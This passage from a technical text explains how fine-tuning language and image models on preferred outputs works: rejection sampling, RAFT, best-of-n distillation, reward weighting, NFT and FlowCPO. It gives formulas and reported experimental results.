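the log-odds of the average win rate. For A this is $\log(0.28/0.12) = \log(0.70/0.30) \approx 0.85$, for B it is 0.20 and for C it is −0.45. The gap between A and C is 1.29, against 1.39 for the Bradley–Terry reward. The order of the answers is always right, because under the Bradley–Terry model a higher reward means a higher average win rate. But the gaps are not exact, and they would change if the same annotators judged the same answers against a different reference model. Against an opponent that always wrote C, for example, the log-odds would match the Bradley–Terry rewards perfectly.

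## Fine-tuning on preferred outputs alone

A developer who accepts the winner distribution as the target doesn't need a new training method. The developer starts with a set of prompts and one or more candidate outputs for each, usually sampled from the reference model. A person or an automated system selects the good candidates, and the developer trains the model on these with its ordinary generative loss. To keep the model from memorising them, the developer stops training once it no longer improves on prompts held back for testing.

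### Letting people choose

A preference dataset already records which outputs people preferred, so the developer only has to remove the rejected ones. Image services also collect such choices as a by-product. Midjourney shows a user four images for each prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that the JourneyDB dataset consists of images that users picked this way. A developer who fine-tunes a model on JourneyDB is therefore training it on users' favourite out of four images, without the other three.

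Rafailov and colleagues tested positive-only fine-tuning as a baseline against DPO. They started with a GPT-J model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it further on summaries that annotators had preferred. The extra training did not significantly improve its summaries when GPT-4 compared them with human-written ones. From the same starting model, the version trained with DPO won about 61% of its comparisons, and the version trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, won 57%.

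The formulas for the winner distribution suggest why the baseline did so little. In the three-answer example, multiplying each answer's share of the winners by its average win rate shows how often a perfect copy of the winners would beat the reference model:

$$0.28 \times 0.70 + 0.33 \times 0.55 + 0.39 \times 0.39 \approx 53\%$$

More data wouldn't raise that figure. Some of the loss comes from noisy verdicts. If annotators never erred and no two outputs were equally good, a perfect copy of the winners would be better than the reference model's output 67% of the time. If they picked the worse output in a quarter of all comparisons, the figure would be 58%. (The annotated summaries came from a different model with similar training, so the formulas apply only roughly to this experiment.)

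The same training helps much more if the starting model is worse than the outputs it learns from. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a language model with no previous dialogue training, on the preferred responses from 112,000 comparisons. The average score of its answers under their reward model rose from −0.44 to 0.77. But the preferred responses averaged 1.87 and the rejected ones 0.16, so the model's average was still closer to that of the rejected responses than to that of the responses it had trained on.

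### Letting a scorer or a checker choose

People are too slow to judge every new batch, so developers often use a reward model instead. Dong and colleagues call their version reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT). In each round, the generative model writes $K$ responses to each of 2,048 prompts, the reward model scores them, and the generative model trains for two passes on the best response to each prompt. The next round starts from the newly trained model. With $K$ between 8 and 32, the reward levelled off after 10 to 18 rounds.

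RAFT raised the fine-tuned LLaMA-7B's score from 0.77 to 2.29 with $K = 32$. PPO reached 2.08, or 2.16 with a weaker KL penalty, though the weaker penalty also made the model worse at predicting held-out preferred responses. On 100 test prompts, human judges preferred RAFT to the first PPO model 66 times, preferred PPO 14 times and called 20 ties. They preferred RAFT to the PPO model with the weaker penalty 44 times to 32, with 24 ties.

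The human votes matter because the reward model that selected the training data also produced the scores. The comparison was also uneven because PPO has to hold four networks in memory at once (the model in training, the reward model, the reference model and a "critic" that estimates future reward), whereas RAFT can load one at a time. With eight 48 GB graphics cards, Dong and colleagues could train only a small set of added weights with PPO, but they updated the whole model with RAFT. The experiment is good evidence that RAFT does well on fixed hardware, but weaker evidence that selection beats reinforcement learning when both have enough memory.

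A larger $K$ gave better results, but with diminishing returns. At one sampling temperature (a setting that controls how varied the samples are), the reward was 2.18 with 8 candidates, 2.25 with 16 and 2.33 with 32. Training took about 5, 6 and 7 hours respectively, compared with 8.7 hours for the fastest PPO run. A higher temperature made the final model's responses more varied but slightly lowered the reward, which more candidates could offset.

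Because sampling and training are separate steps, the selected outputs don't have to come from the model being trained. Dong and colleagues trained GPT-Neo-2.7B, a smaller language model, on LLaMA-7B responses selected by the reward model. It scored 0.74, compared with 0.21 when trained on its own selected responses. The method also works for images with few changes. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, had largely lost the ability to produce images of 256 by 256 pixels. After 8.4 minutes of training on a single graphics card, RAFT raised the model's average aesthetic score on the training prompts, as rated by an automatic judge, from 4.63 to 6.14. DDPO, a reinforcement learning method for diffusion models, needed 415 minutes.

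For mathematics and programming, a checker can replace the reward model, for instance by comparing the final answer with a known solution. RAFT keeps the highest-scoring of the $K$ responses to every prompt, even if all of them are bad. With a checker, the developer can instead keep every correct response and skip the prompts that have none, as in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025). The responses kept for a prompt are then a sample from the reference model's distribution, restricted to correct answers. If three quarters of the reference model's correct solutions to a problem use algebra and a quarter use geometry, a model that imitates them perfectly will keep that ratio and always solve that problem correctly.

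The method is weak on hard prompts because they yield few training examples. With four samples per problem, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time supplies 3.6 training examples on average, while one that it solves 5% of the time supplies 0.2 and has an 81% chance of supplying none. The training set is therefore weighted towards problems the model could already solve. Xiong and colleagues mention a remedy from STaR, a method published in 2022, which puts the answer in the prompt for difficult problems so that the model only has to write the reasoning. However, a model that has seen the answer may write reasoning that only appears to lead to it, and a checker that tests only the final answer would accept this. It would also accept an ordinary solution in which two mistakes cancel out.

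### How far selection moves the model

For a scorer that always picks its favourite of $n$ samples, there are exact formulas for the effect of selection. They assume that the scores are continuous, so that no two samples tie. Give each output a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference model's outputs that score lower. Samples from the reference model are spread evenly over this range, and the best of $n$ has density $n u^{n-1}$. Integrating the logarithm of that density gives the KL divergence from the reference model:

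$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The win rate needs no calculus. Put one more reference sample next to the original $n$. Each of the $n+1$ samples is equally likely to be the best of all, so the newcomer beats the selected one with probability $1/(n+1)$, and the selected one wins with probability

$$\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

The table adds the three-answer example, for a scorer that always ranks A above B and B above C. In that case C survives only if all $n$ samples are C. (The KL and win-rate columns don't apply exactly to the example, because identical answers tie.)

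| $n$ | KL from reference, in nats | Win rate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% | 36% | 39% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 59% | 35% | 6% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 97% | 3% | 0.002% |

Best-of-$n$ comes close to the highest win rate possible at its KL divergence from the reference model. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derive the highest win rate that any model can reach at a given KL divergence. The optimal model multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the output's rank, which is the IPO target from the previous section with noiseless verdicts. At 0.19 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural), it wins 67.6% of comparisons, while best-of-two wins 66.7% at the same divergence. The gap is even smaller for larger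 $n$.

This optimality holds only for win rate, which counts a narrow win the same as a wide one. If the scores have a meaningful scale, such as the number of tests a program passes, a developer might prefer a different trade-off.

The winner distribution in the previous section has $\beta$ fixed at 1. Drawing more candidates removes that restriction. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best-of-$n$ distribution is the optimum of the RLHF objective with $\beta = 1/(n-1)$ and a reward that is essentially $\log u$, the logarithm of the rank. With two candidates, this is the winner objective with noiseless verdicts. Four candidates lower $\beta$ to 1/3, and sixteen lower it to 1/15.

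A logarithm rises steeply near zero and flattens near one. Moving from the 10th percentile to the 20th adds 0.69 to the reward, while moving from the 90th to the 100th adds only 0.11, so best-of-$n$ is better at removing bad outputs than at finding outstanding ones. The reward also depends only on how the responses rank. If a reward model mistakenly gives one response a score of 50 when the others get about 3, the 50 has the same effect as any other top score. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the method harder to exploit. The misscored response is still selected, though, and they warn that too large an $n$ eventually leads to overoptimisation.

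The earlier limit of $n$ times an output's reference probability also applies here, and *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves it. The checker version avoids this limit on prompts where it finds a correct answer, because it never has to return a wrong one, but finding a correct answer may take a very long time.

### Training one model to match the best of n

Best-of-$n$ also works without any training. The developer can sample $n$ responses to each user's question and show only the best, but generating each answer takes $n$ times as much compute. Distillation moves the extra compute into training, so that one sample from the new model is about as good as the best of $n$ from the old one.

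The obvious way to train on preferred outputs alone is to sample $n$ responses to each prompt and fine-tune on the best one. With unlimited data, this reproduces the best-of-$n$ distribution exactly, but in practice it has done poorly. Gui and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on dialogue and summarisation, with eight responses per prompt and an existing reward model in place of people's true preferences. In theory, the best of eight responses beats a single response from the reference model 89% of the time, but fine-tuning on the best responses improved only marginally on the reference model.

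Their remedy, BoNBoN, also uses the worst of the eight responses. If the model matches the best-of-$n$ distribution, its log-likelihood ratio between the best and worst responses must exceed the reference model's by a fixed amount on average:

$$(n-1)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

This comes to 1 for two samples and about 18 for eight. BoNBoN adds a penalty for the squared distance from this number to the ordinary fine-tuning loss. With the penalty alone, the model can lower its loss by making both responses less likely, as long as the likelihood of the worst one falls further, and in the experiments it drifted toward very long responses. The fine-tuning term prevents this by keeping the best response likely. The combined method reached win rates of around 85% with little change in response length, whereas DPO and IPO models with similar win rates produced responses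 nearly twice as long.

Sessa and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about plain fine-tuning. Their method, BOND, treats distillation as matching a distribution, and they compared the two directions of KL divergence. Minimising the forward KL is ordinary fine-tuning on best-of-$n$ samples, while minimising the reverse KL is reinforcement learning on the model's own samples, with the log-rank as reward. On a news summarisation task with $n = 8$, training with the forward KL alone gave outputs a worse average rank than training with the reverse KL alone or an equal mixture of the two. The mixture did about as well as the reverse KL alone and also stayed close to the best-of-8 distribution in both directions of KL. Fine-tuning on selected samples never evaluates the model's own outputs during training, so the loss doesn't specifically penalise the bad ones it still produces.

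The practical version, J-BOND, needs only three samples per prompt at each step. Two come from an "anchor", a slowly moving average of the model's recent weights, and one comes from the current model. The model trains on the better of the two anchor samples with the ordinary loss. The current model's sample gets a reward of $-\log 16 \approx -2.77$ if it scores below both anchor samples, and 0 otherwise. The constant is chosen so that the average reward for an output of median quality equals its log-rank. Such an output falls below both anchor samples a quarter of the time, so its average reward is $-\tfrac{1}{4}\log 16 = -\log 2$.

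J-BOND can make do with two anchor samples because the best of two samples from a best-of-two model is the best of four from the original. As the anchor moves, the selection adds up. On Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, J-BOND achieved more reward for the same KL divergence than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm did at any of four penalty strengths. Google DeepMind used it to train the released models Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1. (The name of a follow-up paper, *Faster WIND* (2024), refers to a quicker way of running the same iterative distillation.)

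### Weighting samples instead of discarding them

Selection makes a yes-or-no decision about each output. In reward-weighted fine-tuning, every output counts, with a weight that is usually exponential in its reward:

$$-\sum_{i} \frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\beta}}\, \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

If the outputs come from the reference model, with many samples this loss is a constant plus the forward KL from the tilted distribution. The method therefore has the same target as RLHF for any $\beta$, but uses ordinary training on a fixed dataset.

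Weighting and selection are two cases of one scheme, which *Beyond Human Data* (2023) derives from expectation-maximisation (EM), a classical algorithm for problems with hidden variables. In this derivation, every output has a hidden label, good or not, and the probability of "good" increases with the reward. The first step weights each output by how likely it is to be good, and the second trains the model on the weighted outputs. A weight of $e^{r/\beta}$ gives reward-weighted fine-tuning. A weight of 1 for outputs that pass a check and 0 for the rest gives rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *BRiTE* (2025) groups this method with many others since 2021 under the name "rejection sampling EM".

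The trouble with exponential weights is that a few samples take nearly all of the total. Suppose four responses have rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3. At $\beta = 1$, their shares of the weight are 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%. The standard way to measure the waste is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

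The four responses are equivalent to about 2.1 equally weighted responses. At $\beta = 0.25$, the top response takes 98% of the weight and the four are equivalent to 1.04, so the developer generates and scores four responses but effectively trains on little more than one.

Best-of-four also trains on one response in four. Weighting uses samples more efficiently than selection when the model has to move only a little, but wastes far more of them when it has to move a long way. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the effective share of the samples is $e^{-1/\beta^2}$ and the tilted distribution lies $1/(2\beta^2)$ nats from the reference model. To move the model by 0.19 nats, as best-of-two does, weighting needs about 1.5 samples for each effective one, while best-of-two needs two. The methods are equally efficient at around five candidates. To move it by 1.84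 nats, as best-of-16 does, weighting needs about 39 samples for each effective one, while best-of-16 needs 16.

Weighting also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, but doesn't change selection by rank. Because Bradley–Terry scores can shift by an arbitrary constant from prompt to prompt, the developer has to normalise the weights within each prompt, as the formula above does. Otherwise, these constants could give some prompts far more weight than others.

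### Rejection sampling against reinforcement learning on mathematics

Xiong and colleagues used mathematics problems to test whether reinforcement learning easily beats selection, as it should if selection wastes so much data. A program scored each response +1 if the final answer was right and −1 if it was wrong. The problems came from a collection of about 860,000, ranging from Chinese high school exercises to olympiad questions. They trained two small language models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. In each round, the model wrote four responses to each of 1,024 problems.

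The methods are more similar than their names suggest. A policy gradient, the kind of update described earlier for RLHF, weights each sampled response by its reward. If right answers earned 1 and wrong ones 0, the wrong ones would have no effect, and an update on fresh samples would point in the same direction as fine-tuning on the right answers. With rewards of +1 and −1, the update also makes wrong answers less likely.

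Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek R1, first subtracts the average reward of the four responses from each reward and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation. If one of the four answers is right, it gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are wrong, every difference is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

The table gives the average accuracy in percent on three mathematics benchmarks.

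| Method | Wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Discarded | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | Discarded | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | Used | 48.8 | Not reported |
| Reinforce (plain policy gradient) | Used | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Used | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Used | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Plain RAFT achieves most of GRPO's performance, and an improved version, RAFT++, nearly matches GRPO on the Qwen model. In RAFT++, the model takes several training steps on each batch, so by the last step it differs from the model that wrote the responses. To correct for this, RAFT++ computes the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability at sampling time, and stops increasing the token's probability once the ratio exceeds 1.2. A version that used the ratio without this limit did worse than plain RAFT.

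An ablation by Xiong and colleagues helps explain why discarding wrong answers does little harm here. They compared GRPO with Reinforce on the LLaMA model and found that most of GRPO's gain came from dropping problems on which all four responses were wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation contributed almost nothing. Much of GRPO's apparent advantage therefore comes from a filter that rejection sampling applies automatically, since a problem with no correct response gives it nothing to train on.

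The wrong answers did matter later in training. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 rounds, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. The slowdown came as the model's entropy fell, meaning that it concentrated its probability on fewer continuations. One possible reason is that four samples can't cover all the correct solutions to a problem. The correct solutions that appear gain probability, partly at the expense of correct ones that didn't, and are then more likely to appear in the next round. Making a wrong answer less likely frees probability for everything else, including solutions that the model hasn't sampled yet.

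The lack of wrong answers is probably only part of the explanation, though. Xiong and colleagues also raised the limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 for the LLaMA model while still training without wrong answers, which kept the entropy more stable and improved the later results. The limit mostly holds back unlikely tokens, since a token at 1% reaches it at 1.2%, while a token at 90% can never reach it. Raising the limit lets the probability of unusual continuations grow further.

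These results may not carry over to human preferences. The checker is almost never wrong about the final answer, and a correct answer is correct whoever reads it, so each accepted response is much more informative than one annotator's verdict. It is also unclear how the gap between RAFT++ and GRPO would change with much larger models or with longer training, which would give a loss of variety more time to hurt performance.

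Another way to deal with the shortage of useful samples is to start reinforcement learning partway through selected ones. *ReST-RL* (2025) filters the model's attempts at programming problems by reward and keeps the beginnings of the selected attempts. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on new endings that it writes itself, instead of training it to copy the old ones. On several coding benchmarks, this outperformed both plain GRPO and a version that used the selected data for DPO.

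### What discarding the losers costs, and when to accept it

The clearest drawback of fine-tuning on preferred outputs alone is that it discards information about what made an output win. Suppose that half of the reference model's answers open with a compliment to the user and annotators don't care either way. Then half of the winners and half of the losers open with a compliment, and comparing the two shows that it makes no difference. Fine-tuning on only the winners trains the model to reproduce the compliments along with everything else. This does little harm if the outputs come from the model itself, because it keeps giving compliments at the same rate, but if they come from another model, it learns that model's habit.

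Fine-tuning on preferred outputs also reduces bad outputs only indirectly. The loss does not penalise wrong answers, which become rarer only because probabilities must sum to one and other answers are gaining. The developer can speed up the decline by generating more candidates or running more rounds, although repeated selection also narrows the variety of outputs. The rejected outputs have already been generated and judged, so using them in training would take very little extra work.

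Still, fine-tuning on preferred outputs alone is hard to beat in some situations, especially when the model is clearly worse than the outputs available to it, like LLaMA-7B before dialogue training or GPT-Neo learning from a larger model. Most of the benefit then comes from the quality of the examples, and comparing them with rejected outputs adds less. A reliable checker also helps, as long as the model already solves a fair share of the problems. The method runs on the same hardware as ordinary fine-tuning, needs no critic or second copy of the model in memory, and has few settings to tune. Because the selected outputs are ordinary text or images, a person can also look through them before training and notice if strange outputs have scored highly, whereas in reinforcement learning there is no pause for this check between scoring and updating.

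Developers of released models have mostly combined fine-tuning on selected outputs with other methods. Gui and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 2 on best-of-$n$ samples during iterative fine-tuning. J-BOND, used for the Gemma models, combines fine-tuning on selected samples with a policy gradient. In DeepSeek R1, rejection sampling came after a long run of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had already improved the model's behaviour by then, so the selected outputs were worth copying and rejection sampling didn't have to discover better ones.

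Another reason to fine-tune image generators on preferred outputs alone is that methods that compare likelihoods have to approximate them, while the plain fine-tuning loss needs no change. Han and colleagues found that positive-only fine-tuning outscored their own two-sided method on several reward measures when the training images did not come from the reference model.

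## Learning from the dispreferred outputs as well

If the reference model wrote both outputs in every pair, using the ordinary loss to train on both would leave the model unchanged, because the preferred and dispreferred distributions average to the reference model's own. The dispreferred outputs help only if the developer treats them differently from the preferred ones. The developer can label them, subtract their loss from the preferred outputs' loss, or fit them with a second model that is tied to the one in training.

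### Adding a quality label

Chain of Hindsight works this way, using a good or bad prefix as the label. With enough data, a model given the good prefix samples from the distribution of preferred outputs, so labelling alone has the same target as fine-tuning only on preferred outputs.

Labels become more useful when the developer also trains the model with the label left out some of the time. The same network then represents both the winner distribution and the distribution of all outputs, and the developer can exaggerate the difference between them:

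$$\pi_g(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_w(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{g}$$

At $g = 1$ this is the winner distribution. At $g = 3$ in the three-answer example, A rises from 28% to 46% and the wrong answer, C, falls from 39% to 20%. A habit that is equally common among winners and losers, such as opening with a compliment, has a ratio of 1, so its frequency does not change.

Image generators already use this technique, called classifier-free guidance, to follow prompts more closely. They compute one velocity with the prompt and one without it, then extrapolate from the second past the first. The formula above holds only approximately for velocities. The technique needs two network evaluations per step instead of one.

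Labels also work for robots. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements, and a value function, which is trained to estimate how well the robot can expect to do from its current situation. An action's advantage is how much better it is than that estimate, and the robot model receives a yes-or-no label based on the advantage. If only a tenth of actions get the good label, asking for that label can make an action up to ten times as likely, whereas asking for the winner of a single comparison can at most double an action's probability.

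Earlier work set the threshold at zero and adjusted the strength with guidance instead. According to *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, strong guidance can push the robot's actions to the edge of their possible range, which makes it behave aggressively. Labelling avoids the policy gradient but still needs a learned scorer, the value function. The trained network can also still produce bad outputs if given the bad label.

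### Subtracting the loser's loss

A more direct approach is to make losers less likely. For a language model, the simplest such loss is

$$-\log \pi(y_w \mid x) + \lambda \log \pi(y_l \mid x),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the loser counts. Suppose the winner already has a probability of 90% and the loser 1%. At $\lambda = 1$, raising the winner to 100% would lower the loss by 0.11. Lowering the loser to one in a million would lower it by 9.2, and the loss keeps falling without limit as the loser's probability approaches zero. Nothing in the loser's term specifies which other answers should gain the probability that the loser gives up.

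Flow models have the same problem with squared errors. Take one position and time that noisy versions of both winners and losers pass through. Suppose that 40% of the passing points belong to winners, with an average velocity of 3, and 60% belong to losers, with an average velocity of 1. Apart from a constant, subtracting the loser's error gives

$$0.4\,(v - 3)^2 - 0.6\,(v - 1)^2.$$

The loss is −0.2 at $v = 2$, about −29 at $v = 10$ and about −2,117 at $v = 100$. It has no minimum because the coefficient of $v^2$, $0.4 - 0.6$, is negative. This happens wherever losers are more common than winners. Both distributions have a total probability of one, so such a region always exists unless they are identical. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the coefficient becomes $0.4 - 0.06$, and the loss has a minimum at $v = 3.35$, slightly beyond the winners' velocity. The loss is then unbounded below only where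 losers are more than ten times as common as winners.

Han and colleagues make the same point about what they call simplified FlowDPO. FlowDPO adapts DPO to flow models by replacing each log-likelihood with a negative squared error, since computing the exact likelihood would require solving a differential equation for every training image. The simplified version leaves out the logistic function and the reference model. The proof that the loss is unbounded applies only to this version, because the full FlowDPO loss, like DPO's, cannot fall below zero. The full loss also has a gradient that fades once the gap between winner and loser is large. But it still falls when the error on losers grows, even if the error on winners grows too, as long as the error on losers grows faster.

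### Estimating a ratio

The logistic function in DPO is one of several ways to keep the comparison under control. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, start from the ratio

$$R = \left[\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]^{\beta}.$$

At DPO's optimum, $R$ equals the odds that an annotator would have given the opposite verdict. If annotators prefer A to C 80% of the time, those odds are 1 to 4, so $R$ should be 0.25. $R$ is also the density of the pair with C as the winner in the dataset, divided by the density of the same pair with A as the winner.

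Statisticians have many losses for estimating such ratios. Kim and colleagues show that a whole family of them, each built from a convex function, has the same optimum as DPO if the model is flexible enough. The losses differ in how much weight each pair gets. Three members of the family are

$$\log(1 + R), \qquad R + \log R, \qquad R^2 - \frac{2}{R}.$$

The expression on the left is the DPO loss. On a pair with a single recorded verdict, minimising any of the three losses pushes $R$ toward zero. The DPO loss then approaches zero, but the other two decrease without limit. At $R = 0.01$ they are −4.6 and −200. If the data contain opposite verdicts on the same pair, each loss has a minimum at the correct value of $R$, because the loss on the reversed examples becomes very large as $R$ shrinks. But such repeated verdicts are rare, so the shared optimum guarantees little in practice.

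Kim and colleagues also propose a version with rescaled gradients. In dialogue experiments with Pythia-2.8B, losses from their family improved both the win rate and the variety of responses compared with DPO, while two earlier families of generalised DPO losses improved one but reduced the other. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with their method had a length-corrected win rate of 55.9% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark.

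### Giving the losers a model of their own

Subtraction fails because one model has to fit the winners and misfit the losers, and there is no limit to how badly it can misfit them. *NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced negative-aware fine-tuning for mathematics problems. This method instead fits the wrong answers with a second distribution, which needs no separate network because it is derived from the one fitted to the correct answers.

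Suppose that the current model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, solves a problem a share $s$ of the time. Its answers are then a mixture of correct and wrong ones:

$$\pi_{\text{old}} = s\,\pi^+ + (1-s)\,\pi^-$$

Here $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the distributions of its correct and wrong answers. If the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, is supposed to become $\pi^+$, the matching model of wrong answers must be

$$\pi_\theta^- = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}} - s\,\pi_\theta}{1-s}.$$

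The developer trains the main model $\pi_\theta$ on correct answers and $\pi_\theta^-$ on wrong ones, using the ordinary likelihood loss for both. Since $\pi_\theta^-$ depends on $\pi_\theta$, training on a wrong answer also changes the main model.

Suppose the old model solves a problem 25% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. At the start, $\pi_\theta^-$ gives that answer a probability of $(0.30 - 0.25 \times 0.30)/0.75 = 0.30$. As the probability under the main model, $\pi_\theta$, falls to zero, the probability under $\pi_\theta^-$ rises to 0.40 and the loss drops from 1.20 to 0.92. The loss can't drop further because the main model's probability can't go below zero. Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and capacity, training on the wrong answers alone would turn $\pi_\theta$ into $\pi^+$.

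The practical version is less exact because Chen and colleagues apply the mixture formula, which describes whole answers, to each token separately. They do this because the probabilities of whole answers vary so much that training becomes unstable. A token's implied probability under $\pi_\theta^-$ can then turn negative, so they replace low values with a small positive floor. They also drop problems that the model always or never solves and give harder problems more weight.

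With a particular choice of weights, NFT's update on fresh samples is identical to GRPO's. The methods differ only after the model has moved away from the one that generated the answers, when GRPO cuts off the gradient at a fixed limit and NFT changes it smoothly. Chen and colleagues report that, in tests on 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, NFT was significantly better than rejection-sampling fine-tuning and matched or beat GRPO.

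Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, applied the idea to images, where the mixture formula carries over to velocities. Among the noisy points at a given position and time, let a share $\alpha$ come from good images. The old model's velocity there should be the average

$$v_{\text{old}} = \alpha\, v^+ + (1-\alpha)\, v^-,$$

so the direction from $v_{\text{old}}$ toward the good images is exactly opposite to the direction toward the bad ones. Zheng and colleagues can therefore use two mirrored velocity fields, with $v_{\text{old}}$ halfway between them:

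$$\mu = (1-b)\,v_{\text{old}} + b\,v, \qquad \nu = (1+b)\,v_{\text{old}} - b\,v$$

The loss fits $\mu$ to good images and $\nu$ to bad ones. Only the field $v$ is trained, and it also generates images after training. The number $b$ sets how far $\mu$ and $\nu$ move when $v$ changes. (The papers call it $\beta$, but it isn't the $\beta$ of RLHF.) In each round, the model makes 24 new images per prompt, and a scorer gives each image a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much it counts as good and how much as bad.

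DiffusionNFT raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator with 2.5 billion parameters, from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 rounds. GenEval automatically tests whether an image shows the combination of things that the prompt describes. When Zheng and colleagues removed the loss on bad images, the reward collapsed almost immediately. They point out that rejection-sampling fine-tuning, by contrast, works well for language models.

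### FlowCPO, step by step

DiffusionNFT needs new images and scores in every round. Han and colleagues designed FlowCPO to use mirrored velocity fields with a fixed set of preference pairs.

They start from the earlier result that maximising expected reward moves a model toward the distribution of preferred outputs, $\pi^+$, and away from that of dispreferred outputs, $\pi^-$. Both KL terms in that result are reverse, so to use a fixed dataset, Han and colleagues need forward KL. Turning both terms around and keeping the minus sign would bring back the problem of subtraction, because $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^-\|\pi)$ becomes infinite once the model stops producing some of the losers. FlowCPO instead has a separate model distribution for each target and adds the terms:

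$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+ \,\|\, \pi_\theta^+) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi^- \,\|\, \pi_\theta^-)$$

The distributions $\pi_\theta^+$ and $\pi_\theta^-$ are those that the mirrored fields $\mu$ and $\nu$ generate from noise. Han and colleagues then replace each KL term with a flow matching loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\mu(X_t^w, t) - u^w\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nu(X_t^l, t) - u^l\big\|^2$$

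Here $X_t^w$ and $X_t^l$ are noisy versions of the preferred and the dispreferred image, and $u^w$ and $u^l$ are their target velocities. Both terms are squares, so the loss can't be negative when $\lambda \ge 0$.

At the position in the earlier example, the average velocity is $v_{\text{old}} = 0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 1 = 1.8$. With $b = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the loss there is

$$0.4\,(v - 3)^2 + 0.6\,\big((3.6 - v) - 1\big)^2,$$

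which has its minimum at $v = 2.76$, close to the winners' velocity. With $b = \tfrac12$, the main field has to move twice as far to shift $\mu$ and $\nu$ by the same amount, and the minimum is at 3.72, beyond the winners. A small $b$ therefore works like guidance that has become part of the model.

Replacing the KL terms relies on the upper bound mentioned earlier, the flow matching loss plus a constant. Han and colleagues prove it under these conditions:

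- the path from noise to image is a straight line, and the model starts from exactly Gaussian noise;
- all the densities along the path are positive and smooth;
- the velocity field and its derivatives stay within limits that don't depend on the network's parameters;
- the images have finite variance, and the gradient of their log-density stays finite on average as the noise goes to zero.

Real images may well violate the condition on the gradient. If they lie on a thin surface in the space of possible pixel values, the gradient grows without limit near that surface. The constant can also be large, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean a lower KL divergence. The bound applies to the distributions that $\mu$ and $\nu$ generate, but users get images from $v$, which equals $\mu$ only at $b = 1$. The proof therefore makes the loss a reasonable choice but doesn't guarantee that the final model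 matches the winners.

### Why the old model has to lag behind

In FlowCPO, $v_{\text{old}}$ is a copy of the network whose weights are an exponential moving average (EMA) of those in training, not the frozen reference model. At each step, each weight in the copy becomes 99% of its previous value plus 1% of the current network's value.

This lag is what separates the method from subtraction. Han and colleagues prove that, for $\lambda = 1$, the FlowCPO loss equals

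$$b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sub}} + b(b-1)\,\mathbb{E}\,\|v - v_{\text{old}}\|^2_{w} + b(b+1)\,\mathbb{E}\,\|v - v_{\text{old}}\|^2_{l} + \text{constant},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sub}}$ is simplified FlowDPO, and the subscripts mean that the distance is measured on noisy winners or losers. If $v_{\text{old}}$ caught up with the network after every step, both distances would start each step at zero and have no gradient, so the update would be the same as under subtraction. The loss has a floor only while $v_{\text{old}}$ stays put. As Han and colleagues say themselves, having a lower bound doesn't ensure stable training.

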